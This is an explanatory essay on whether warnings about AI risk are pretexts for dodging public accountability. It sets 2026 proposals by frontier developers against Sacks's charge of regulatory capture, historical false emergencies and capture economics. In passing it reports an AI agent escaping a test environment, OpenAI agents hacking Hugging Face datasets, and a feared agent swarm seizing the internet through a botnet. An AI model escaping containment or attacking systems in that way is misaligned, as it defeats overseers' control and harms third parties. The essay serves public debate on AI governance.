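# Is AI Risk Urgency Used as a Pretext to Avoid Public Accountability?

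## What is the charge that AI urgency is a pretext?

People who build AI, govern it or campaign about it often make urgency claims, which say that a threat is so near or so grave that somebody must skip, shorten or replace a normal step in public procedure, such as a vote, a hearing or a safety rule. Critics say that some of these claims are pretexts, meaning that the speaker has a different reason and gives this one because it is easier to defend. They suspect that talk of catastrophe, or of a race against a rival, helps companies and governments avoid explaining themselves to anyone who could impose consequences.

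On 30 November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies asked for limits on their own industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a law to supervise and slow the most advanced AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control. According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry instead of the public. His reason was that large companies could afford the rules and startups could not.

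That exchange mixes the question of whether AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, which depends on what AI systems can do, with the question of whether he appeals to that danger honestly. Sacks could be right about one and wrong about the other.

Sacks had made the charge before. When Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay in October 2025 recommending "appropriate fear" of AI, Sacks replied that the company was pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle*. But people who want more regulation also make the charge. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no rules, and also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

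Several groups take part in the argument. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, issue many of the warnings and would be subject to any new rules. The Trump administration sets federal policy and has so far settled for voluntary commitments from the companies. Congress could bind every developer in the country, while states such as California pass their own laws. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, examine developers' models and safety practices. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) sorts people who write manifestos about AI risk into existential-risk proponents, who stress catastrophe; accelerationists, who want to unleash the technology; and critical scholars, who point to present harms rooted in inequality.

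### The parts of an urgency claim

An urgency claim contains a threat, a deadline, an exemption and somebody who would act. The exemption is whatever the speaker asks for: secrecy, freedom from a rule, a rule that burdens others, or the power to decide alone. In Amodei's essay, the threat is misuse of AI and loss of control over it. The deadline is roughly now, as he calls the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". He wants Congress to pass a law covering frontier AI, with Anthropic taking first steps voluntarily in the meantime. That request counts as an exemption only to the extent that the law would burden Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic, which Sacks alleges it would.

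A listener can accept some of these parts and reject others. If the threat is real but distant, for example, ordinary lawmaking has time to deal with it and the deadline is false. Setting a deadline requires comparing how fast the technology moves with how fast institutions move. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, a sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. AI models, he wrote, could hardly program at all four years earlier and now produce most of the leading AI companies' code. Others can check both halves of this comparison, but rapid progress in coding is only indirect evidence of how soon a model could escape control, and legislatures do sometimes act quickly. Vaguer deadlines are harder to test. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down* (2026), the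 former congressman Brad Carson urged Congress to listen "before it's too late", which by itself gives no date.

Even if the threat and the deadline are both real, the exemption may be unnecessary. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks made this argument in September 2026, when he told the two companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. He preferred product liability, under which makers pay for the harm their products do, to a system of official approval. His argument has some force, because a company that fears its next model can stop training it without anyone's permission. The developers answer that a cautious company just falls behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment,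 the company suspended both the training and the testing of its strongest models "at a real competitive cost". Slowing the field requires a common rule if rivals would overtake a company that stops, but not if they would stop too. This is a disagreement about how rivals behave, so evidence about the danger of AI will not settle it.

Finally, even if everything else holds, the wrong person may be asking to act. Most of Karpf's complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is about this. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes harm more likely and calls Amodei's proposals "potentially good ideas". But he objects to the AI industry shaping its own supervision when the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition agency, could hold the companies liable more aggressively.

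### Catastrophe claims and race claims

Urgency claims about AI usually rest on one of two threats. In a catastrophe claim, the threat is harm from AI itself, such as loss of control or a mass-casualty attack. In a race claim, the threat is that a rival, usually China or another company, will get ahead.

The catastrophe claim and the race claim often support opposite policies. More time for testing reduces the danger if it comes from AI itself, but increases it if it comes from a rival's lead. One example is a rule that makes developers wait some weeks before using a new model to build its successor. Someone persuaded by the catastrophe claim would consider the rule a sensible precaution, while someone persuaded by the race claim would think it would help China.

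One speaker can claim both that AI could be catastrophic and that a rival must not build it first. Amodei wants to slow down, yet he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". These positions are consistent, since a developer could believe in both dangers and look for the slowest pace that keeps the lead. But holding both lets the speaker cite the risk of catastrophe against a proposal to go faster and the rival against a proposal to stop. A cynic would value that freedom, but a sincere person facing two real dangers would argue the same way, so the combination alone is poor evidence of bad faith.

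The type of claim is only loosely tied to policy in other ways too. OpenAI uses the race between companies as an argument for regulation, saying that shared rules would keep careful developers from being left behind. Fear of catastrophe can also be used to support faster development. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that alarm and hype reinforce each other, since the prospect of disaster justifies faster investment in "safer" systems while the promised benefits secure the money and authority to build them. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) goes further and counts talk of existential risk among the things that reinforce "calls for unregulated progress". This does not fit well with the events of 30 November 2026, when Amodei issued a catastrophe claim and asked for a government power to block the training or release of models. It would be more plausible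 as a description of race claims.

### Four things the charge can mean

Someone who calls an urgency claim a pretext may mean that it is a lie, that it is exaggerated, that the danger is real but cited for another purpose, or that the speaker's interests have shaped a sincere belief. Evidence for one of these accusations may not support the others. The examples below illustrate the four meanings and are not findings about anyone's motives.

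One form of the charge is that people who warn about AI are lying about believing in the danger. For example, an executive might privately think talk of human extinction is nonsense but repeat it because investors hear it as praise for the product. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that cynics make this claim, reasoning that investors will assume an AI clever enough to kill everyone is also clever enough for office work.

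Someone who exaggerates a danger believes in it but claims more than the evidence supports. A laboratory might find that its model helps a novice with one step in growing a pathogen, then announce that anyone can now make a biological weapon. Sacks alleged something like this when he told CBS News (2026), in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". His charge of regulatory capture is a separate one.

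A speaker can also cite a real danger for some other end. In July 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI went onto the internet and examined datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in what became known as a hacking incident. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* objects that talk of "rogue" and autonomous agents presented a company's security failure as an unpredictable quirk of behaviour, when familiar law on cybersecurity, product safety and corporate responsibility could have dealt with it. On this reading, a true account of the threat served to postpone the question of who was to blame.

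The remaining possibility is motivated reasoning, in which a person comes to believe what is convenient without intending to mislead anyone. Karpf suspects something close to this in Amodei. He grants that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but observes that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. He expects commercial ambition to distort Amodei's good intentions.

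A claim of AI urgency is a pretext in the strict sense only if the speaker knowingly uses it to hide another reason. The claim may be a lie, an exaggeration, or a true warning cited for an undisclosed purpose. Motivated reasoning is not pretext, because the speaker is acting for the stated reason, although the public may end up with an equally bad rule.

The differences between these charges matter when judging a defence. Alexander argues that all the stories of a corporate plot are "clearly false". He says researchers with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, and cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10 per cent or more. He also shows that Amodei was debating the risk in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. This is good evidence that the companies are not lying. It also counts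 against the idea that they exaggerate the danger beyond what other experts believe, though the experts could all be wrong.

It is a much weaker answer to Karpf, because self-interest may shape a person's view of the remedy without changing their view of the danger. Amodei holds that a responsible company pulls its competitors toward better practice, most strongly when it is in the lead. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field, and says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Someone who has sincerely feared AI since 2013 could still find it easy to believe that the world is safer with his own company in the lead.

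### What public accountability requires

The standard definition comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union. For Bovens, accountability exists when one party, the actor, must explain and defend what it has done to another party, the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may then suffer consequences. These can include a fine, a veto or a ruined reputation, but some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. Bovens therefore says transparency is not enough, since a company can publish a great deal without any particular body having the job of scrutinising it.

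For accountability to be public, Bovens explains in *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability*, the account must be open to the general public and concern the public domain. He has state bodies mainly in mind but includes private ones that exercise public privileges or receive public money. Whether this extends to frontier AI developers is debatable. The case for including them is that outsiders bear the results of their choices. Amodei writes that the risk of misuse or loss of control depends on which safeguards developers build, how they test them, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) applies Bovens's scheme to AI, with developers among the actors and courts, supervisors and auditors as possible forums.

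The offers of autumn 2026 meet the definition to different degrees. An essay addressed to the world, however frank, is not account-giving, because its readers cannot compel an answer. OpenAI's proposal had no forum yet, since, as Constantin noted, it left open who would check compliance and what would follow a breach. Anthropic went further and committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Bovens accepts obligations that an actor imposes on itself, so a voluntary scheme can still qualify, and a damning report could hurt the company. Karpf doubts that this is enough. He points out that supervisors sit inside banks because governments require it, and that monitoring does not work without the threat of heavy fines.

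Bovens argues that accountability serves democratic control, checks concentrated power, and helps people learn. When the people who decide how powerful AI behaves bypass it, voters and legislators lack both the information to judge a developer's decisions and a means of changing them, and no independent body can block those decisions. The developer misses criticism that might have exposed a mistake, and its competitors cannot learn from that mistake. Legitimacy also suffers, because people accept authority more readily when they can question it. OpenAI says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but society needs an institution through which to make that decision.

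Urgency is a better excuse for skipping consultation before a decision than for refusing to explain the decision afterwards. Bovens separates the two, treating only the later explanation as accountability. A firefighter who has no time to ask before breaking down a door can still explain why afterwards. Someone who wants to avoid that explanation too therefore needs a reason besides urgency. But after a catastrophe that killed everyone, nobody would be left to hear an explanation, so people who take such dangers seriously have a motive to demand checks before AI systems are trained or released.

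Critics allege that urgency claims serve three uses, and each damages a different part of the relationship between actor and forum:

- Secrecy deprives the forum of information. A developer or government says that disclosure would help attackers or rivals, and withholds material that would also have revealed its own failings.
- Blocking regulation removes the forum or its powers. The White House supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, arguing, as Axios reported, that fifty sets of rules would sow chaos and slow innovation. This is a form of preemption, the overriding of state law by national law, and a national rule can do it without putting anything in its place. Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt", and it failed.
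- Entrenchment, the protection of established firms from competition, leaves the forum standing but turns its rules to the advantage of companies it should be judging. The danger justifies requirements that smaller firms cannot afford.

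## How have false or inflated emergencies worked in politics?

Governments used claims of danger to win exemptions from public accountability long before anyone worried about AI. Some of these episodes are old enough that the secret papers are now public, so historians can compare what officials said with what they knew. Outsiders can seldom do that with an AI developer. In one episode officials made an honest mistake, but at the time it looked much like the other cases.

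### Two theories of how emergencies are made

Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book, treats declaring an emergency as a political act. Wertman and Kaunert (2023) list its main components as a threatened thing with a claim to survive, such as a nation, an actor who declares that its existence is in danger, and an audience whom the actor must persuade. If the audience agrees, the actor gains the legitimacy to take extraordinary measures. The book compares such a declaration to placing a bet or naming a ship, because saying the words performs the act (quoted in E-International Relations).

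Urgency claims are often made to a legislature or court, which is also the body that should question the speaker. Once it has accepted the emergency, it has a stake in having been right, which complicates its job of holding the speaker accountable.

Securitisation theory does not distinguish true alarms from false ones. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) summarises the theory as holding that security "is not an objective condition" but a status that speakers win for an issue. The paper counts talk of existential risk from AI as a securitising move because it mobilises attention, authority and resources. That label fits whether or not the risk is real.

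Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) is more useful for explaining why false alarms succeed. Snyder wanted to know why great powers kept expanding until it ruined them, based on arguments that competent strategists could have refuted, such as that attack is easier than defence or that a small setback far away would bring down everything else. Part of his answer, according to *Snyder*, a summary at adambrown.info, is that expansion hurts society as a whole, but a few people can collect most of the benefits.

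Those few often hold the information too. Snyder (2003) writes in *Imperial Temptations* that before the First World War the German army and navy kept secret the internal documents that showed serious gaps in their offensive plans, so civilians lacked the facts to criticise the military's public claims. The directors of the Krupp steelworks also subsidised the belligerent Navy League. In imperial Japan, a civilian planning board did point out contradictions in the militarists' case. Its experts were thanked for their analysis but lost their jobs.

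Snyder argues that small groups get their way in a large country through logrolling, in which they trade support for each other's projects. *China & Snyder’s “Myths of Empire” (1)*, on the blog Duck of Minerva, explains that none of the groups may want a war, but their demands add up to a more belligerent policy than any of them would have chosen alone.

Snyder also describes what the political scientist Stephen Van Evera called "blowback". Kaiser Wilhelm's ministers knew that they were manipulating the public, but the generation that grew up on their arguments believed them completely. The same claim of urgency can therefore start as a pretext and later become a sincere belief. Snyder is also wary of inferring motives from timing. Some sceptics in 2002 expected the alarm about Iraq to fade right after the November congressional elections. It did not, and he thinks their cynicism was unjustified.

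### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. For the next three years American politicians and commentators warned that the Soviet Union would soon have many more ICBMs than the United States, which they called a "missile gap". John F. Kennedy made this warning part of his 1960 presidential campaign.

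The warnings drew on secret intelligence estimates. Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates, reviewed their record in 1968 in papers included in the CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970). The table combines his figures with the Army and Navy's dissent, which Bird and Bird report in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM strength around mid-1961 |
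|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles possible |
| February 1960, main estimate | 140 to 200 on launchers |
| 1960, Army and Navy dissent | about 50 missiles |
| September 1961, after satellite photography | 10 to 25 launchers |

Even the last figure was somewhat high. Most histories now put the true number at about four. (The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose chapter on the affair Bird and Bird reprint, dates the forecast of 500 to the end of 1961 or 1962, which makes the early error a little smaller.)

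The estimators knew that they had very little information. Stoertz writes that they would have preferred to give no numbers, but that defence planners needed some and the threat was too important to leave without an estimate. They also decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean that nothing had been deployed. This was reasonable because they could not see most of the Soviet Union, but it meant that almost nothing could have proved the forecast wrong.

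Kaplan traces the number 500 to an earlier scare about Soviet bombers. Air Force intelligence had assumed that a Moscow factory built bombers in batches of ten. CIA economists studied photographs of the aircraft and found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19, which meant the factory built them in batches of five. The bomber forecast collapsed, and according to Kaplan, the Air Force then essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

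Snyder's concentrated interests are easy to find here. A large Soviet force justified a large American one and a bigger share of the budget for the Air Force. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, had the claim checked and found no support for it. The Soviet Union had fired six ICBMs. Lanphier objected that a country could not deploy hundreds of missiles after six tests. He was right, but the error was in the forecast of hundreds of missiles rather than the CIA's count of tests. Dulles and his staff came to the same conclusion over the following months.

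President Eisenhower had better information than his critics, much of it from the U-2 spy plane, but he could not use it to answer them because the plane was so secret that nobody in Congress knew it existed. Secrecy therefore protected the exaggeration, though the alarmists were not the ones hiding the evidence. The Army and the Navy made the lowest and most accurate estimates of the Soviet threat, but few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took them seriously, partly because the two services competed with the Air Force for money and stood to gain if the threat was small.

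The missile gap claim mostly brought more money for weapons. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 prompted new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic attack programmes. Congress voted on the spending, so this weakened accountability less than suspending a law would have, but members did not know how far the agencies disagreed. The error came to light fairly quickly, because satellites began to photograph the Soviet Union in August 1960. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, publicly described American nuclear superiority. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 new Minuteman missiles.

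### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer USS *Maddox* in international waters. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) stresses that there is no doubt about this attack. The Johnson administration then announced a second attack, on the night of 4 August, against ships that had done nothing hostile. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, assured the Senate that the Navy's activities were unconnected to South Vietnamese raids on the North.

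No second attack took place in the Gulf of Tonkin, as Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, concluded from the agency's own files. His paper *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* found that the North Vietnamese navy spent the night salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August and did not know where the American ships were. The officer commanding the American patrol had radioed his doubts within hours. A Navy pilot overhead, who said he had the best seat in the house, saw only black sea and American gunfire.

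The signals evidence overrode these doubts. According to Hanyok, NSA staff left nearly 90 per cent of the relevant intercepts out of their reports, and what they passed on supported the story of an attack. The administration's main proof was a translation that joined two unrelated messages into one, and the original Vietnamese text has since disappeared. Hanyok does not call this a conspiracy. He found that people were trying to back up the Navy's account, not inventing evidence or colluding at all levels.

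Hanyok's evidence points to officials below the president who selected what he would see, although people usually remember the affair as a president's lie. Louis Giles, the NSA's director of policy, replied in the agency's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that Hanyok had strengthened the case against a second attack but tried to refute some of his other statements, and Hanyok answered him in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). None of this clears the White House. Hanyok says the resulting resolution gave Johnson the free hand he had wanted, and the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war that leaked in 1971, showed that officials had drafted such a text months earlier. Most likely, Johnson's officials believed in the attack, at least at first, and had little reason to look hard at a report that suited them so well.

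American aircraft struck North Vietnam on 5 August. Two days later Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which let the president use force in Southeast Asia without a declaration of war. Only two members, both senators, voted against it. The resolution would expire when the president decided that the region was secure or when Congress ended it. More than half a million American troops were in Vietnam at the war's height.

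Outsiders had doubted the second attack since the late 1960s, but the NSA officially maintained that it had happened. Hanyok's study appeared in a classified journal in 2001 and reached the public only in 2005. According to a *New York Times* report quoted by the National Security Archive, senior NSA officials had resisted releasing it for fear of "uncomfortable comparisons" with the flawed intelligence used to justify the war in Iraq.

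### Korematsu and the missing evidence

In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt let military commanders exclude anyone they chose from areas they designated. General John DeWitt, who commanded the defence of the West Coast, used this power against everyone of Japanese ancestry. The government confined about 120,000 people in camps without charges or hearings, and roughly two-thirds of them were American citizens. Fred Korematsu, a welder born in California, refused to leave his home area and was convicted. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three.

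The government claimed that Japanese Americans might be helping the enemy, and that it could not separate the loyal from the disloyal quickly enough. In his official report, DeWitt cited radio and light signals to enemy ships. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, accepted that the military had thought the need great and that "time was short". In dissent, Justice Frank Murphy pointed out that nearly four months had passed between Pearl Harbor and the first exclusion order, and almost eleven before the last people left. He also quoted a growers' spokesman who admitted wanting Japanese farmers gone for selfish reasons, a very clear case of Snyder's concentrated interest.

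Other parts of the government had evidence against DeWitt's claims. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had investigated the signalling stories and found nothing to support them. Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer, had estimated that fewer than 3 per cent of Japanese Americans were potentially dangerous and advised judging people individually. Two Justice Department lawyers, Edward Ennis and John Burling, drafted a footnote to warn the Court that the department had information contradicting DeWitt. The War Department objected, and the lawyers' superiors weakened the footnote so much that the judges could learn almost nothing from it.

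In his original report, DeWitt wrote that time was not the problem, because he thought it impossible to tell loyal Japanese Americans from disloyal ones however long the government took. This racial judgement would have undermined the lawyers' argument that there had been no time for hearings. The War Department had the passage changed, and officers burned copies of the first version. The researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found a surviving copy in the National Archives in the early 1980s, and the legal historian Peter Irons found the memos about the footnote. Federal judge Marilyn Hall Patel threw out Korematsu's conviction in November 1983.

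Of the cases here, this comes closest to a pretext in the strict sense, because DeWitt had put his real reason in writing and the War Department replaced it with one that was easier to defend in court. Still, many officials did fear sabotage, and some may have believed that haste was necessary.

The measure also outlasted whatever threat there had been. The American victory at Midway in June 1942 ended any serious prospect of a Japanese invasion, but the exclusion lasted until January 1945, and the last camp closed in 1946. The Supreme Court did not disown its ruling until 2018.

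### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, began with a sincere claim that the United States was in a race with Germany. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, largely written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs. The letter added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The fear was sensible, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier, and Germany did start a research programme. The Allies did not know that in 1942 the German authorities concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and kept the work small.

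The Manhattan Project spent about two billion dollars, and most members of Congress who voted for the money did not know what it was for. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

By then insiders already knew that the United States had no rival in the race for the bomb. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an American mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, when he heard that the Germans had given up, but hardly anyone followed him. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan.

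By that time the project had other purposes, above all defeating Japan. Four decades later, Rotblat recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, say in early 1944 that its real aim was to subdue the Soviet Union. Whether or not Rotblat remembered the words exactly, the work could continue without deception. Thousands of people were close to finishing something remarkable, and the original reason had stopped mattering to most of them. Szilard, who had pressed for the bomb when he feared a German one, was an exception. In 1945 he organised a petition against using it on Japan without first offering terms.

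A warning about the bomb itself had much less force than the warning about Germany. In *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, Matthew Rendall describes his own research and argues that when nuclear weapons were invented, people disagreed about whether they threatened humanity's existence. He gives this disagreement as one of two reasons why states built them and still have them. The claim of a race had led to a technology that could do far more damage than losing the race would have, and by then it was too late to treat the technology as the emergency.

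### What the cases have in common

People who might have objected could not see the evidence. Officials withheld it from the Supreme Court and, in the Tonkin affair, from their own president. In the missile gap debate, secrecy hampered those trying to calm fears. Secrecy did similar damage whatever its purpose, because people who cannot see the evidence have to trust the speaker.

Deadlines discouraged people from asking for more evidence. Congress voted three days after the supposed attack in the Gulf of Tonkin. During the missile gap scare, the deadline was a predicted year of maximum danger, which forecasters kept moving back as it approached. In February 1960, intelligence estimators moved the date by which they expected the Soviet Union to have 500 missiles back to mid-1963 or later. Honest forecasters revise their dates when they learn something new, but few of the people repeating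 the alarm in public heard about the change.

Nobody was required to check afterward whether the claims had been true. Congress did not require Johnson to return with proof once the shooting had stopped. Kennedy did ask his national security adviser in 1963 for a history of the missile gap, but that inquiry was internal. The public corrections came mostly from historians, campaigners and litigants, and in the Tonkin and Korematsu cases they took about forty years, by which time it was too late to punish the people responsible.

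The measures then gained defenders. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* observes that people who run security programmes naturally justify them by the danger they confront, and come to exaggerate that danger as it shrinks. The bomb project shows that this can happen even when a programme begins sincerely. An end date is therefore more useful than a promise of good faith to anyone deciding whether to grant an exemption.

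### Where the comparison with AI fails

Unlike a government, an AI company cannot intern people, bomb a foreign port or make it a crime to publish its documents. It has to ask a government for most of what it wants, often over the opposition of rivals, so the public has more chances to object than Fred Korematsu had. Its counterpart in the missile gap would be Convair, which needed a senator to make its case. The comparison with past emergencies is closer when a government itself claims that AI is urgent. It is also closer on evidence, because a developer can keep its most capable models and internal test results secret without any power to classify them.

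In the earlier cases, the people who made false or inflated claims of emergency wanted more freedom or more money for themselves. Many AI warnings, including Amodei's, come with requests for rules that would also bind the speaker, whereas DeWitt never asked for a body that could overrule him. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture could still be right, but the history of invented military threats offers little support for it.

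Scientists outside the companies also share part of the concern. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that many of the experts who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI were independent of the industry. This differs from the Gulf of Tonkin, where no outsider could check the intercepts.

Outside experts were also involved in the missile gap debate, so their involvement in AI risk is less of a difference than it might seem. The CIA consulted about 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the Air Force, also worried about Soviet missiles, and thought they were being careful by testing their conclusions against an attack with only 150. They did not know that some agencies expected 50, because after 1958 they received only the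 Air Force's figures. Their agreement added little evidence, since it relied on the same source as the claim.

AI researchers are better placed than RAND was, because they can experiment on released models and publish what they find. They can say much less about unreleased models, where outsiders still rely heavily on what the company tells them. A company that warns of catastrophe is at least describing something in its own laboratory, which it could open to inspectors, whereas a claim about a race depends on what a rival is doing in secret. Secrecy of this kind led to the mistaken claims about the missile gap and the German bomb. Rendall and colleagues cite Snyder on this point. They compare the technology industry's lobbying about China to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign threats, though they allow that some of the people involved probably believe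 what they say.

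## Do warnings of catastrophe profit the companies that issue them?

Critics suspect that frontier developers benefit from warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. The warnings might bring in rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, advertise how powerful the companies' products are, or draw attention away from harm those products already do. A company has little reason to fake a warning if it gains nothing from it, but proof of a gain would not show that the warning is a pretext, because a company can also profit from a warning it believes.

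### Why a company might want to be regulated

The standard explanation of how regulation can benefit the companies it covers comes from the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, whereas many people had assumed that the public imposed it on business. A government can do what a company cannot do alone, such as keep out new competitors or fix prices. The few firms that benefit each gain enough to hire lobbyists and follow every detail. Hardly any customers find it worth objecting, because the cost is spread across so many of them that each loses only a little.

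Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how moral arguments can help pass regulations that also serve commercial interests. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported it for religious reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because it shut their legal competitors for a day each week. The Baptists were sincere, and their support gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, cast chief executives who ask for AI regulation as the bootleggers.

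A company can even profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a rule adds one dollar to a large firm's cost per unit and three dollars to its competitors'. Some competitors cut production or close, and the market price rises. If it rises by more than a dollar, the large firm earns more on every unit it still sells.

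These theories explain why a company might want regulation, but a good rule can benefit companies too. Capture is easier to spot when the details of a rule depart from its stated purpose in a way that benefits someone. In a well-known case, American clean-air legislation of 1977 led to a requirement that new coal power stations install equipment to remove sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur western coal. The requirement did little extra to clean the air, but it protected eastern mines, whose coal contained more sulphur.

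### What the developers proposed in 2026

Anthropic's requests became more demanding during the year. In his June essay, Amodei proposed that qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model's release. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, though he would also accept private testers that the government authorises and inspects.

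By September, Amodei wanted the whole field to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, agreeing on common limits among democratic countries, and then seeking an understanding with authoritarian governments.

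The November essay turned this into an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026) summarises the terms in *AI*, a newsletter for investors. Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and the government could stop a training run as well as a release. An agency would hold back any model whose capabilities had outgrown its safeguards. Parekh considers this close to a licence to train. Amodei also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. Federal law would mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that complied could still be sued.

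OpenAI's proposals left more open. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's June plan in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and concluded that OpenAI had worked out the preemption of state law in far more detail than how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing. Parekh notes that the November essay by Altman and Brockman gave the government no role in enforcing the limits it proposed.

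### Would the rules crush smaller firms?

Sacks objected that Amodei's November plan would impose fixed costs, which stay roughly the same however much a company sells. A safety audit of a model may cost a start-up nearly as much as it costs Google. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, according to VandeHei and Allen, but they would not work for the many small custom models businesses were beginning to use.

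A hypothetical rule that costs every firm it covers $20 million a year shows how strong the effect could be. The largest firm in the table earns $68 billion, close to the $65 billion annual pace that Bloomberg reported for Anthropic in August.

| Firm's annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost if the rule starts at $500 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $68 billion | 0.03% of revenue | 0.03% of revenue |
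| $600 million | 3.3% of revenue | 3.3% of revenue |
| $40 million | 50% of revenue | nothing |

Without a threshold, Sacks is right. The rule would barely affect the largest firm, but the smallest would probably close or stop building models. With the threshold, the smallest firm pays nothing and gains a slight advantage over the largest.

Recent state laws include such a threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual computer calculations). Its heaviest duties fall on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting their affiliates. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Smaller developers that train such models have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about them and reporting critical safety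 incidents, normally within 15 days. Even these developers can pay for a training run of that size, so they are hardly small start-ups.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect in January 2027 and follow the same pattern. New York requires developers above the $500 million threshold to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An audit is the kind of fixed cost that worries Sacks, so the threshold is especially important in Illinois.

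Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, from 2025, would also exempt start-ups and very small companies. The framework that Anthropic (2026) released in June lowered the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations but kept a financial test. It would cover only developers that meet the threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

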